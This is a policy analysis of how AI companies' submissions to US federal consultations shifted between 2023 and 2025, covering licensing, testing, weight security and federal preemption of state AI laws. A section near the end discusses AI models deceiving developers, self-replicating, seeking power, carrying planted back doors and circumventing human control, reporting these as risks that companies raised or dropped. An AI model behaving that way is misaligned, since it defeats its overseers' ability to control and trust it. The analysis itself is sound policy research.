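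Support for the AI Safety Institute is the safety content that Meta most clearly dropped. Meta asked for the institute to be funded in 2024, but by Platformer's count the word "safety" does not appear in its 2025 filing, so the filing cannot have mentioned the institute by its full name. Platformer also reported that most of the filing argued for open models, which left little room for anything like the nine pages on evaluations and safeguards. Meta had already opposed binding rules in 2024, so it had no proposals for compulsory tests or licences to drop.

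## Microsoft, Amazon and IBM: the established suppliers

Microsoft, Amazon and IBM sell AI mainly to businesses and governments. Their submissions help show whether safety content declined across the industry or only among the developers of frontier models. All three companies answered the Action Plan consultation in early 2025, but only Microsoft has a confirmed submission from 2023. In 2023 Microsoft, like OpenAI, supported licences for highly capable models, but it seems to have left this out in 2025. IBM asked for less in 2023, and Amazon's earlier position is unclear.

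### Product assurance and catastrophic risk

A bank that buys an AI system to assess loans wants evidence that the system works, protects customers' data and complies with the law. Suppliers provide this evidence through documentation, bias tests, technical standards and sometimes audits. This is product assurance, and it was the main subject of NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023).

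Business customers will probably want product assurance under any president, but they have less reason to ask about catastrophic risk, because most victims of an engineered epidemic would have no contract with the company whose model helped cause it. They therefore put little pressure on suppliers to prevent catastrophes.

A count of the word "safety" can mislead, because companies use it for different subjects. IBM used it six times in its 2025 case for open models alone, while Anthropic used it three times in its whole submission. Yet Anthropic's first request was for the government to test powerful models, whereas IBM argued against mandatory outside audits. In *The Role of AI in National Security*, an undated statement to the Senate on behalf of Microsoft, Chappell grouped safety with reliability and accountability, qualities an army would want in any equipment it buys.

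Some proposals serve both purposes. Funding NIST well, for example, would allow it to write documentation standards for loan software and design tests of whether AI models help people make biological weapons.

### Microsoft in 2023: licences and "safety brakes"

According to Torres, Microsoft told NTIA in June 2023 that the government should require licences for foundation models and for the companies that provide their computing infrastructure. In a policy blueprint published that year, about four months after NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework (a voluntary guide to finding and reducing risks), Microsoft asked the government to build on the framework and promote it through federal purchasing rules. The company also wanted the law to require "safety brakes" on AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, so that people could stop it.

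In July, Microsoft (2023) published voluntary commitments, including one to support "the development of a licensing regime" for highly capable models. It also promised to exchange information about critical threats to such models and to keep its own high-risk models "within human control". The last promise goes beyond product assurance because it concerns what a system might do against its operators' wishes.

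Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, took some of these proposals to the Senate in September. Smith (2023) endorsed many of the principles in a bipartisan outline for AI legislation by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley. He said the law should require safety brakes for highly capable models in critical infrastructure. It should also require developers to know their customer, their cloud and their content, an idea that comes from banking, where firms must check who their clients are. AI developers would have to know who was using their models and where the models were running, and would help people recognise content made with AI.

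Microsoft's proposals were close to OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor and ran OpenAI's models in its data centres. Both companies could also have afforded a licence more easily than a small competitor, although Microsoft would have needed licences for its computing services as well.

### Microsoft in 2025: trust, standards and defence

Microsoft had begun to emphasise opportunity before the Action Plan consultation opened. Fox Business' *Microsoft offers incoming Trump administration suggestions on AI policy* describes an essay in which Smith compared AI to the invention of electricity and called it a "golden opportunity" for America.

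In its March submission, Microsoft said it was investing more than $50 billion in American AI infrastructure that year. It asked for a modern electric grid, permits for data centres, and more domestic manufacturing of grid components and AI hardware, according to PYMNTS. It also wanted access to publicly funded data for training AI, national programmes to teach AI skills, and laws against deepfake fraud.

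National security was another major theme. Carvão and colleagues quote Microsoft's request that defence and intelligence agencies adopt American AI models, and its warning about threats from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Microsoft pointed out that its classified cloud already gave agencies access to advanced models. It would profit from wider adoption, so this part of the submission also promoted its own services.

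Microsoft still wrote about trust, which it presented as a condition for the widespread use of AI. It said people had to trust the technology to perform well and organisations to use it properly. It asked the government to fund NIST adequately so that the United States would keep leading in the measurement science and standards that encourage adoption.

Microsoft had made nearly the same argument in September 2021, before ChatGPT existed, when it told NIST that a risk framework could help build trust and advance innovation (Microsoft, 2021). In February 2024, Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, likewise urged NIST to help companies, civil society and governments agree on common practices. Microsoft thus continued to support product assurance under both Biden and Trump.

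Its 2025 submission doesn't seem to repeat its proposals on highly capable models. Neither PYMNTS nor Carvão and colleagues at Harvard mention licences, safety brakes or human control in their accounts of it. These summaries could have missed a short passage, but the Harvard researchers read the whole submission looking for advocacy on catastrophic risk, so they would probably have noticed a renewed call for licences. The original is among the responses that NITRD published.

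One 2023 proposal, that developers should know their customers and their cloud, did return in a different form. Meyer reports that Smith, in a separate post about Biden's diffusion rule, asked for more money to enforce the requirement that the most advanced exported chips go only to data centres the government had certified as secure. Smith said this would stop Chinese companies from renting computing power from small operators in Asia and the Middle East that ask few questions about their customers. The purpose was now to keep chips from China. Enforcement would also have helped large, certified cloud companies such as Microsoft compete with those smaller operators.

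Smith's two appearances before the Senate show a similar change of emphasis. He began his May 2025 testimony, *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025), by saying that AI could become "the most useful tool for people ever invented", then discussed how Americans would compete, prosper and stay secure. The comparison with September 2023 is imperfect because the 2025 hearing was about strengthening American computing and innovation, while his 2023 testimony was about how to regulate AI.

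Microsoft also kept describing risks when asked about them. In April 2025, a month after the Action Plan deadline, it published its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which answers standard questions about managing AI risks, starting with how the company defines and classifies them. So the omissions in March are weak evidence that Microsoft had stopped managing severe risks, and better evidence of what it wanted from the Trump administration.

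### IBM: voluntary assessments and open models

Christina Montgomery signed IBM's 2025 submission as its chief privacy and responsible technology officer. She had testified beside Altman at the Senate hearing in May 2023, where she asked Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. For higher-risk uses, she said, companies should have to assess the impact of their systems and attest that they had done so.

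In its *RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, dated 28 February 2025, IBM still argued that governments regulate how people use tools, not the tools themselves. It wanted most regulatory attention to go to "consequential decisions", meaning those with a legal or similarly serious effect on a consumer. But IBM now favoured a weaker duty, proposing "voluntary impact assessments (not mandatory third-party audits)" and asking Congress not to require such audits in any federal AI law.

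IBM did not explain why voluntary self-assessment would be enough. A company that tests its own hiring software may overlook bias that would be expensive to fix. Laws against discrimination would still apply, as IBM noted, but a rejected applicant may never learn that the software was at fault.

IBM supported some binding rules. It said controls on high-risk AI could include prohibited uses and requirements to tell people when they are dealing with AI and what data developers used to train it. IAPP highlighted these requirements in its summary of the submission. They are mostly product assurance measures. Roughly a quarter of IBM's text is about this kind of regulation, including a request for federal law to override state AI laws.

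This approach does not fit catastrophic risk well. A law focused on consequential decisions, such as those about a consumer's loan or job, would not cover someone who uses a model to design a pathogen. IBM accepted that foundation models might need new rules "at some point", but thought that trying untested solutions was not worth the damage a badly designed rule would do.

IBM devoted much more space to open models. It argued that when more people can inspect a model, they are more likely to find and fix its weaknesses. Its example was "self-destructing models", a technique intended to make a model harder to adapt for harmful purposes, which researchers were able to develop because they had access to model weights. The example shows that researchers need access, but a developer could give it to them without publishing the weights to everyone. Even if the public finds a flaw in an open model,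 the developer cannot repair the copies people have already downloaded.

The only severe danger IBM discussed in any detail was AI help with biological weapons, and it discounted that risk. It cited a March 2024 article by RAND, a research organisation, and said that leading models had given malicious users no advantage over ordinary internet searches. The article was nearly a year old, and the field was changing quickly. Six days after IBM's letter, Anthropic sent OSTP its less reassuring findings on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and biological weapons. Those findings are a good reason not to rely on RAND's older result, though they do not prove that open models were already dangerous.

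IBM's trade association, BSA, which represents business software companies, may have moved in the same direction. In July 2023, it told OSTP that it supported legislation requiring impact assessments from organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. By 2025 it was backing voluntary accountability measures, according to Carvão and colleagues. Their description of its 2025 position is brief, so BSA may still have supported some legal duties.

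### Amazon: electricity and classified clouds

Amazon's main request in March 2025 was for more electricity. It asked the government to simplify approval for nuclear projects and encourage investment in power plants and transmission lines, so that supply could keep up with demand from AI. It also wanted federal agencies to replace their own data centres with cloud services, and schools and employers to teach people how to use AI at work.

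Amazon asked for sustained investment in classified AI infrastructure for national security agencies. It promoted its Top Secret Cloud and Bedrock, a service that gives customers access to AI models. Amazon has long had a commercial interest in this market. According to Fox Business' *Amazon to invest up to $50B to build AI infrastructure*, its cloud division serves more than 11,000 government agencies and has been approved to handle data at every US classification level since 2017. Amazon later announced an investment of up to $50 billion in the kind of government computing it had recommended.

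Amazon discussed oversight in general terms. It supported "appropriate risk-based governance practices" developed with federal agencies, and international standards that would let companies follow similar rules in different countries. "Risk-based" means stricter precautions for more dangerous uses, but the published accounts don't say which uses Amazon considered dangerous or whether it thought any precautions should be compulsory.

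Carvão and colleagues also say that Amazon saw open models as a security risk. In the sentence they quote, however, Amazon only asks the government to consider how AI could strengthen cyber defence, which does not establish its view of open models. The short summary of IBM's submission in *How Tech and Civil Society Are Nudging Trump on AI Policy* (Lima-Strong, 2025) covers only the company's ideas for using AI in government and leaves out its positions on audits and open models. The accounts of Amazon's submission could similarly have left out a passage on severe risks.

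In July, Amazon welcomed the finished Action Plan and again said that the country must prioritise energy and infrastructure for data centres. Anthropic, in which Amazon was a major investor, responded to the same plan by asking for legal duties on transparency and catastrophic risk. Amazon evidently did not make the same requests, despite its investment.

It is unclear whether Amazon's position changed between 2023 and 2025, because its 2025 requests alone can't show whether it had dropped proposals on severe risks or had never made any.

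### Steadier views or a lower starting point?

Microsoft and IBM kept more of their product assurance text than OpenAI, which had dropped nearly all of its own by March 2025. In 2025, Microsoft was still asking for a strong NIST, and IBM was still asking for documentation of training data. Customer demand is a plausible reason, but it cannot be the whole explanation because OpenAI also sells to businesses.

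Microsoft's position on the most capable models changed about as much as OpenAI's. Both companies supported licences for these models in 2023, but neither appears to have asked for licences in March 2025.

IBM changed less, mainly because it had less to withdraw. In 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft were supporting licences, IBM opposed regulating the technology itself. But it retreated on product assurance too, going from supporting compulsory impact assessments to preferring voluntary ones.

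## Requests that federal law override state AI laws

In early 2025, several companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI, asked the federal government to override state AI laws. OpenAI made this the first of its five strategies, although its 2023 letter to NTIA had not raised the subject. The requests matter for safety because some state bills would have put legal duties on the developers of the most capable models. Asking Congress to override those bills meant asking for less oversight, unless federal law put something in their place.

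### How preemption works

The Constitution's supremacy clause makes federal law prevail over state law when the two conflict. Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is express when Congress states in a statute which state laws it overrides. It is implied when the statute doesn't say so but a court finds that nobody could obey both laws, that the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or that federal rules already cover the whole field.

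A federal agency's regulations can also override state law, but only if Congress gave the agency that power. An executive order alone cannot, as TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* pointed out soon after the companies filed their submissions.

The effect on developers depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules. Suppose a state requires developers to report serious incidents within 15 days. If Congress makes 30 days the only deadline nationwide (a ceiling), developers have 30 days everywhere. If Congress makes 30 days a minimum standard (a floor), the state can keep its shorter deadline. If Congress only bars states from regulating AI for some period (a moratorium), developers have no deadline.

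Some supporters of preemption were open to it with or without federal standards. The lawyer Oliver Roberts, who argued for it in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), suggested that the federal government could set standards for frontier models or "simply prevent the states from doing so without any federal standards".

### From common standards to overriding the states

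In 2023 OpenAI told NTIA that it wanted to harmonise what different bodies expected of AI developers, and it named NIST's risk framework as part of that effort. Anthropic warned of a patchwork of competing certifications in different countries. Neither company asked Congress to override state AI laws.

A search for "patchwork" would therefore wrongly count Anthropic's 2023 letter as a complaint about state laws and miss OpenAI's wish for consistency. In 2025, OpenAI and Google did use the word to refer to state laws. OpenAI wrote of a "patchwork of regulations" that could slow innovation, and Google wrote of a "chaotic patchwork of state laws on frontier AI development".

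The table shows what the seven companies wanted in early 2025. The entries for Meta, Microsoft and Amazon come from press accounts of their submissions.

| Company | Position on state AI laws | Laws affected | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Asked for preemption | All state AI bills in one passage, laws on frontier model security in another | Voluntary testing and technical standards |
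| Google | Asked for preemption | Laws affecting frontier models | A national framework, with few details |
| IBM | Asked for preemption | State AI laws | Rules for high-risk uses, without mandatory outside audits |
| Meta | Complained about fragmented rules | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic | No request | None | None |
| Microsoft | No request reported | None | None |
| Amazon | No request reported | None | None |

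Google wanted "federal preemption of state-level laws that affect frontier AI models". Almost any rule about chatbots affects such a model, so preemption could extend far beyond safety laws. Google also wanted a national approach to privacy. It said its "unified national framework" for frontier models should protect national security and let American innovation thrive, but Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* noted that it was unclear what Google wanted the framework to look like. If the framework contained only the voluntary evaluations and application-specific rules Google requested elsewhere in the filing, frontier developers would be freed from state duties without taking on federal ones.

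Meta warned that differing state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation, according to PYMNTS. Neither PYMNTS nor Platformer, which had a copy of the submission, mentions a request for preemption, so it is unclear whether Meta made one in March. In August, however, Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were pressing the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. By then, five states, including Texas and California, had passed significant AI laws.

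Anthropic left the subject out in March. Under the position it took in July, states would give way only once a federal rule existed.

Amazon's reported request for consistency concerned international standards, not state laws. But the company could oppose state laws through Chamber of Progress, a trade group to which it and Google both belonged. The group's director of state government relations told Bloomberg Government that lawmakers should be "inviting innovation, not driving it away from the state".

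Companies that don't build frontier models also asked for preemption. PYMNTS lists Uber and JPMorgan Chase among them. Their requests suggest that the cost of complying with many different laws was a real concern, since state laws on frontier model safety would have little effect on either company.

### OpenAI's exchange: testing for relief

OpenAI proposed a voluntary testing arrangement in which companies would give the government access to their models and knowledge in exchange for relief from state legislation. The Commerce Department, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute, would give companies a single "front door" to federal agencies. A company that joined would receive classified intelligence about threats, an easier route to federal contracts and protection for any information it shared.

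The company would also receive "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". OpenAI cited SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, as an example of such a regulation.

It is unclear how much state law OpenAI wanted to displace. The proposal opens by offering the private sector relief from "the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" in the states, but the later passage covers only rules on frontier model security, and only for companies that take part. Lehane talked to Axios about protection from dozens of state laws, according to Transformer. States could still regulate the use of AI in hiring under the narrowest reading, but could hardly regulate AI at all under the broadest.

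OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that preempting state AI laws would need an act of Congress. It therefore needed a federal statute that would bind the states but leave developers free to choose whether to cooperate. Meyer wrote that OpenAI did not want federal legislation, which is true of legislation imposing duties on developers but not of legislation overriding state laws.

OpenAI's proposal can reasonably be seen as a safety measure. Federal experts can use classified knowledge about weapons that no state agency has, and OpenAI wanted them to help write standards for protecting frontier models against national security risks. The offer of legal protection might also persuade developers to accept testing they would otherwise refuse.

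But the government would have given up a lot for something it largely had. As Meyer noted, most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, had already volunteered for this kind of testing under Biden. OpenAI also didn't say what would happen if a test found a serious danger. It didn't propose that officials could delay the model's release, or that the company would lose its protection if it ignored the result. A state law with penalties, or the threat of a lawsuit, would at least give a developer a reason to fix the problem.

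OpenAI's proposal combines safety content with deregulation, but more of it is deregulation. It would have been a stronger safety proposal if it had limited legal protection to companies that fixed the dangers testers found. As written, it would have replaced possible legal duties with a voluntary programme. Most of those duties did not yet exist in March 2025, since SB 1047 had never become law. A paragraph count can't show this, because the same passage adds one check on developers and removes others.

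### Why the request came in 2025

When companies answered NTIA in June 2023, there was little state AI law for a federal law to override. Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. That summer both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of large models liable under what Roberts called "ambiguous and underdeveloped testing standards". Eight Democratic members of Congress urged Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, and he did.

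State AI legislation continued after the veto. Roberts listed 18 other California AI laws that took effect in 2025, a bill similar to Colorado's that Virginia's legislature had passed, and another comprehensive bill in Texas. Two bills aimed at frontier developers, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, were also under discussion when OpenAI filed its submission. SB 53 had the same author as SB 1047. By the end of 2025, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), every state had introduced AI legislation and 38 had adopted some.

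Preemption had also come up in Washington before Trump returned to office. In December 2024, a bipartisan House task force on AI observed that Congress could preempt state AI laws. The request became more attractive under the new administration, because OSTP had asked how to avoid placing burdensome requirements on private companies and Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress.

The submissions are not enough to separate these two causes. The last Biden-era consultation closed in March 2024, before Colorado passed its law and before SB 1047 reached the governor. The companies therefore got their first opportunity in this series to complain about the new state laws at the same time as their first to address the new administration.

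The state bills are a good explanation for why OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state AI laws, but a weaker one for why it offered so little in return. A company worried only about conflicting state laws could have asked for one binding federal law. Anthropic faced the same bills and the same president in March and did not ask for preemption.

### The case for a single national rule

The companies' most practical argument is that complying with different state laws is costly. A developer that sells one model in every state could face 50 definitions of AI, 50 sets of tests and 50 agencies to report to. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, cites contradictory online safety rules that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or storage of the personal data they could use to do it. In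 Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, he also says that small businesses bear the heaviest costs and that some services might withdraw from states where compliance is too difficult.

The industry's figures are less persuasive than this example. CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expected from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

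Counts of introduced bills also exaggerate the burden. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) told OSTP that action on more than 1,100 state bills would create an "enormous barrier" to AI adoption. CCIA counted 1,134 bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131, about one in nine. That is still a lot of laws to follow, but the total doesn't show how many apply to AI developers.

A better argument for a national rule is that states are poorly equipped to regulate AI where it touches national security and foreign affairs, as Roberts argued in Bloomberg Government. He also objected that California, home to several leading developers, could in effect set policy for everyone else. The argument for a national rule is most convincing for catastrophic risk, because an engineered disease would spread across state borders. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who opposes broad preemption,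 agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

OpenAI also argued that state laws could weaken US competitiveness and security because they were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones. The same would be true of a federal law, so the argument supports having fewer rules of any kind but gives no reason to prefer national rules to state ones.

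### The critics' case

Critics of preemption mainly object that there is no federal rule to replace state laws. Ropes & Gray wrote in March 2026 that no significant federal legislation or regulation of AI had followed the administration's policy statements. At the panel Keith covered, Fiefia said that states had stepped in because Congress had not acted, and that their experiments would give federal lawmakers examples to build on.

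Some supporters of a moratorium replied that Congress needed time. Richards, writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, said Congress could use a pause on state laws to write a targeted framework. But a pause would also remove the industry's strongest reason to want a federal law, which is to escape the state ones. Although a pause that expired after a few years would put some pressure on Congress, developers would have no new state duties in the meantime. Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" when discussing a later proposal.

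Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections in federal law. Courts could then resolve direct contradictions between state and federal law under the ordinary rules of implied preemption. Schruers told the same panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the goal was a harmonised national approach.

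The two positions are more similar than they seem. If the federal standard were as strict as the strictest state law, few states would have a reason to go further, and companies would get most of the consistency they want. In return, they would have to accept a binding and demanding national rule, which is more than OpenAI offered in 2025.

### The defeated moratorium and the executive order

The first serious attempt in Congress to override state AI laws was a 10-year freeze on state regulation of AI, included in a 2025 tax and spending bill. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Executive Says Government Regulation of AI Could Limit Progress*, the freeze exempted state measures that would "remove legal impediments" to AI systems or help people deploy them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the freeze from the bill.

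The administration then tried to limit state laws without Congress. The Action Plan, published later that month, gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications and broadcasting, a role in evaluating state AI rules. TechFreedom, a technology policy group, told OSTP in the office's autumn consultation that the FCC had no power to override those rules, according to the group's summary, *On AI Regulation FCC FTC Must Stay Within Statutory Authority*. OpenAI again proposed a version of its exchange in that consultation.

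On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to counter state AI laws, which he could not cancel himself. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge those laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

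Two states ended up with weaker rules than their legislators had first proposed or passed. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a law based on giving people notice. EPIC said the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

In Utah, Fiefia had proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. The White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Federal pressure probably contributed to both outcomes, although no federal law overrode either state's laws.

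In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comment on a proposed statement that a law like Colorado's original one is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". EPIC replied that the FTC had no authority to preempt state law. By late November no court had settled the question.

### From a freeze to a federal floor

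In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws. Representative Yvette Clarke said the plan was "written by Big Tech, for Big Tech", according to Common Dreams. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

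The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, is narrower than the 2025 freeze. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold Anthropic had suggested for registration in 2023. It would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about risks. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors and regulate the companies and people who use AI. Even so, the act would have blocked the main duties in Fiefia's Utah bill.

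Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, which changed the prospects for preemption again. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that turned the clause into a floor, allowing state laws more protective than the federal one to survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

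By the start of December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. Trahan's outline is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's March 2025 proposal, under which companies that volunteered for tests would be exempted from state laws on frontier models. Her outline would give developers binding federal duties and leave stricter state laws in force. She had not released the full text by the end of November, and it is unclear who would decide whether a state law was stricter. That decision could be hard if, for example, a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but fewer audits.

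## Whether safety was recast as national security

In March 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both gave national security as the reason for government testing. Platformer thought Anthropic was doing this on purpose, to interest the Trump administration in the risks of AI by "couching them in the language of national security", and compared the company to a dog owner hiding a pill in peanut butter. Platformer made this claim only about Anthropic, but it could apply to any company whose vocabulary changed in the same way. If the claim is right, and the risks being raised were still the same, some of the fall in safety content was only a change of wording.

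### Four questions for each passage

One way to find out is to take a passage from 2023 and the closest passage from 2025, and ask four questions about each:

- What harm does the company fear?
- Who or what would cause it?
- What should be done about it?
- Who would be obliged to do it?

A company recast its proposal if it changed only the stated reason, but it made a different proposal if the harm or the obligation changed, even if the wording stayed similar. A change in the cause of the harm or in the remedy is less decisive, because the same security measure can stop both a foreign spy and a dishonest employee.

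The phrase "national security" was already in use in 2023, so it does not by itself prove that safety was recast. Anthropic told NTIA that frontier models could bring unforeseen risks, "even rising to the level of national security concerns", and gave this as a reason to register large training runs. It also warned that the theft of a developer's technology could threaten national security, and that careless disclosure could reveal weaknesses to malicious actors.

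OpenAI began citing national security before the change of administration and stopped mentioning public safety after it. In June 2023, OpenAI justified licences by citing risks to "public safety" and did not mention national security. In March 2024, while Biden was still president, it wrote twice of "public safety or national security". A year later, OpenAI (2025) wrote often about national security and never about public safety.

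The table applies the four questions to Anthropic, which wrote enough in both years for a full comparison.

| Subject and year | Harm | Cause | Remedy | Who is obliged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, 2023 | Design of weapons, type not named | Mainly a model acting on its own | Tests against a risk threshold, outside red-teaming | Developers, once good tests and testers exist |
| Weapons, 2025 | Biological weapons | Adversaries and other malicious users | Government testing | Federal agencies; developers only if there is evidence of critical risks |
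| Weight security, 2023 | Misuse of a stolen model, loss of costly technology | Hackers and thieves, leaks through auditors | Secure software standards, two-person control of access | Frontier developers |
| Weight security, 2025 | Misuse of a stolen model, damage to export controls | Mainly foreign adversaries | New NIST standards, shared intelligence | Federal agencies; companies that sell to the government |
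| Loss of control, 2023 | Deception, self-replication | The model | Tests and interpretability research | Government to fund the work; developers to test |
| Loss of control, 2025 | Too little control over highly agentic models | Unclear | One study | Energy Department and director of national intelligence |

### Testing for biological weapons

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, raised the risk of biological weapons before the company's submissions covered it. At his Senate hearing in May 2023, he said that the government needed new rules for AI tools that could help people make bioweapons, The Washington Times (2023) reported. The industry therefore did not come up with this concern for the Trump administration.

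In its 2023 letter, Anthropic mentioned weapons while discussing how to test for systems "autonomously taking dangerous actions in the world". The danger in that passage was the model itself, although Anthropic worried elsewhere about a criminal retraining a model for harmful purposes. In 2025, Anthropic worried that powerful AI would help adversaries.

A test of weapons knowledge is useful whether the concern is a person misusing the model or the model pursuing a dangerous goal on its own, because it shows what the model can do. But the two risks need different safeguards. Screening customers and refusing suspicious requests may stop someone planning a poisoning, but would do little to stop a model acting on its own.

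The harm and the remedy are similar enough in the two years to support Platformer's reading, but the obligation was weaker in 2025 because developers' duty to test depended on evidence of critical national security risks. Semafor noted that government testing would change little for Anthropic, which had already let the American and British governments test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Safety was only partly recast as national security, which is why Anthropic's measured safety share for 2025 depends so much on how safety is defined, and why the Harvard prompt favoured a national security label.

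OpenAI's position changed more. In February 2024 it described its biological experiment to NIST as part of its work on "catastrophically dangerous risks", and it still thought that developers of the most expensive models should assess such risks before release. In 2025 it instead proposed a testing arrangement that was "purely voluntary and optional".

### Protecting model weights

The security of model weights needed the least recasting as national security, since that was already one of Anthropic's reasons for it in 2023. That year Anthropic wanted the government to require two existing sets of software-security standards, one of them from NIST. Developers would have to assess threats, strictly control access and monitor for new dangers. Anthropic also thought AI companies should adopt a rule, already used by several large technology firms, that two people must approve any access to sensitive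 data and that the access must be temporary. The rule would make theft harder for a spy, a criminal or a disgruntled employee.

By 2025 the incentive to steal AI models had clearly grown. In 2023 Anthropic said that a model's weights might represent tens of millions of dollars or more in computing power, and in 2025 it said that individual AI systems commanded valuations "in the high billions". The first figure is a cost and the second a valuation, so they are not directly comparable. Among other measures, Anthropic wanted technical standards for keeping weights encrypted even while a model is running.

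Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic changed the obligation it supported more than the harm it cited. The standards it supported in 2023 would have bound every frontier developer, whereas a company could avoid the purchasing rules it supported in 2025 by not selling to the government. Anthropic therefore weakened the obligation and kept a reason it already had, which is almost the opposite of recasting safety as national security.

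OpenAI also began to describe the harm as theft of American intellectual property rather than danger to the public. The security measures might be the same, but companies already have a commercial reason to protect valuable models. They have less reason to protect an old model that has lost its commercial value but could still help someone build a weapon.

### Loss of control and deception

The danger that a model will deceive its developers or escape their control is the hardest to recast as a national security issue, because it can arise without a foreign government's involvement. In 2023 Anthropic listed deception and autonomy as examples of "critical risks from advanced AI". It proposed tests for both and hoped that interpretability research would eventually help detect deception before a model's release.

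It also described an experiment in which a language model wrote true-or-false statements to test other models for worrying traits, such as a desire to acquire power. Human checkers agreed 90 to 100 per cent of the time that the statements tested the intended trait.

Anthropic's 2025 submission doesn't mention deception. It includes autonomy in its definition of powerful AI, as the ability to "autonomously control technology instruments like mice and keyboards", but doesn't warn about it. The earlier concern appears only in a proposal to study how to ensure "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models".

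Even this is ambiguous, because "control" could mean control over what the model does or over who has it. The study is the last item in a list of measures to protect AI laboratories, and Anthropic said these measures would make it harder for bad actors to misappropriate American technology.

In early 2024, OpenAI told both NIST and NTIA that it was tracking the risk of models operating autonomously. The closest it came to raising this risk in 2025 was asking the government to check foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". A back door is a hidden weakness or behaviour that somebody has planted, so a model with one might deceive its users on behalf of whoever planted it. Checking foreign models for these threats would not reveal whether an American model had developed harmful aims of its own.

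Respondents could raise the subject with this administration. Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, quotes a submission to the same consultation from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank. CNAS suggested that American and Chinese experts work together on dangerous behaviour in AI models, including deception, attempted self-replication and "circumventing human control". It considered these narrow technical problems less contentious than disinformation or human rights.

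A think tank has no AI model to sell, so it risks less by describing how models might go wrong. But the administration was somewhat open to the subject, since its Action Plan supported research on keeping AI systems under control. The CNAS proposal treats China as a partner in solving a shared problem, which is hard to combine with an argument for beating China. That conflict may also explain why the danger fit so poorly in the companies' 2025 submissions.

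The 2025 submissions still covered weapons testing and the security of model weights, but they proposed weaker duties for developers. Loss of control almost disappeared from them. Platformer was right about Anthropic's language, but the company had also changed its policy requests.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies may have left their industry body to discuss catastrophic risk. Six of the seven, all except IBM, belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit that develops common practices for managing severe AI risks. The Forum's *FMF Response* (2025), sent to OSTP on 14 March, is less than 1,000 words long and is almost entirely about safety.

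The Forum focused on CBRN and advanced cyber threats. It asked the government to invest in the science of measuring AI risks, build test facilities at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, and work with the UK's AI Security Institute and similar bodies. It also supported voluntary government testing of models before and after release. It used the phrase "national security and public safety" five times, so it kept public safety, OpenAI's reason from 2023, alongside the newer reason of national security. It did not mention China, copyright or state laws.

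This is some evidence that companies, especially Meta and Amazon, left the subject to groups they belonged to. Neither company is known to have discussed AI-assisted biological weapons in its own March submission, but both were members of a group that did.

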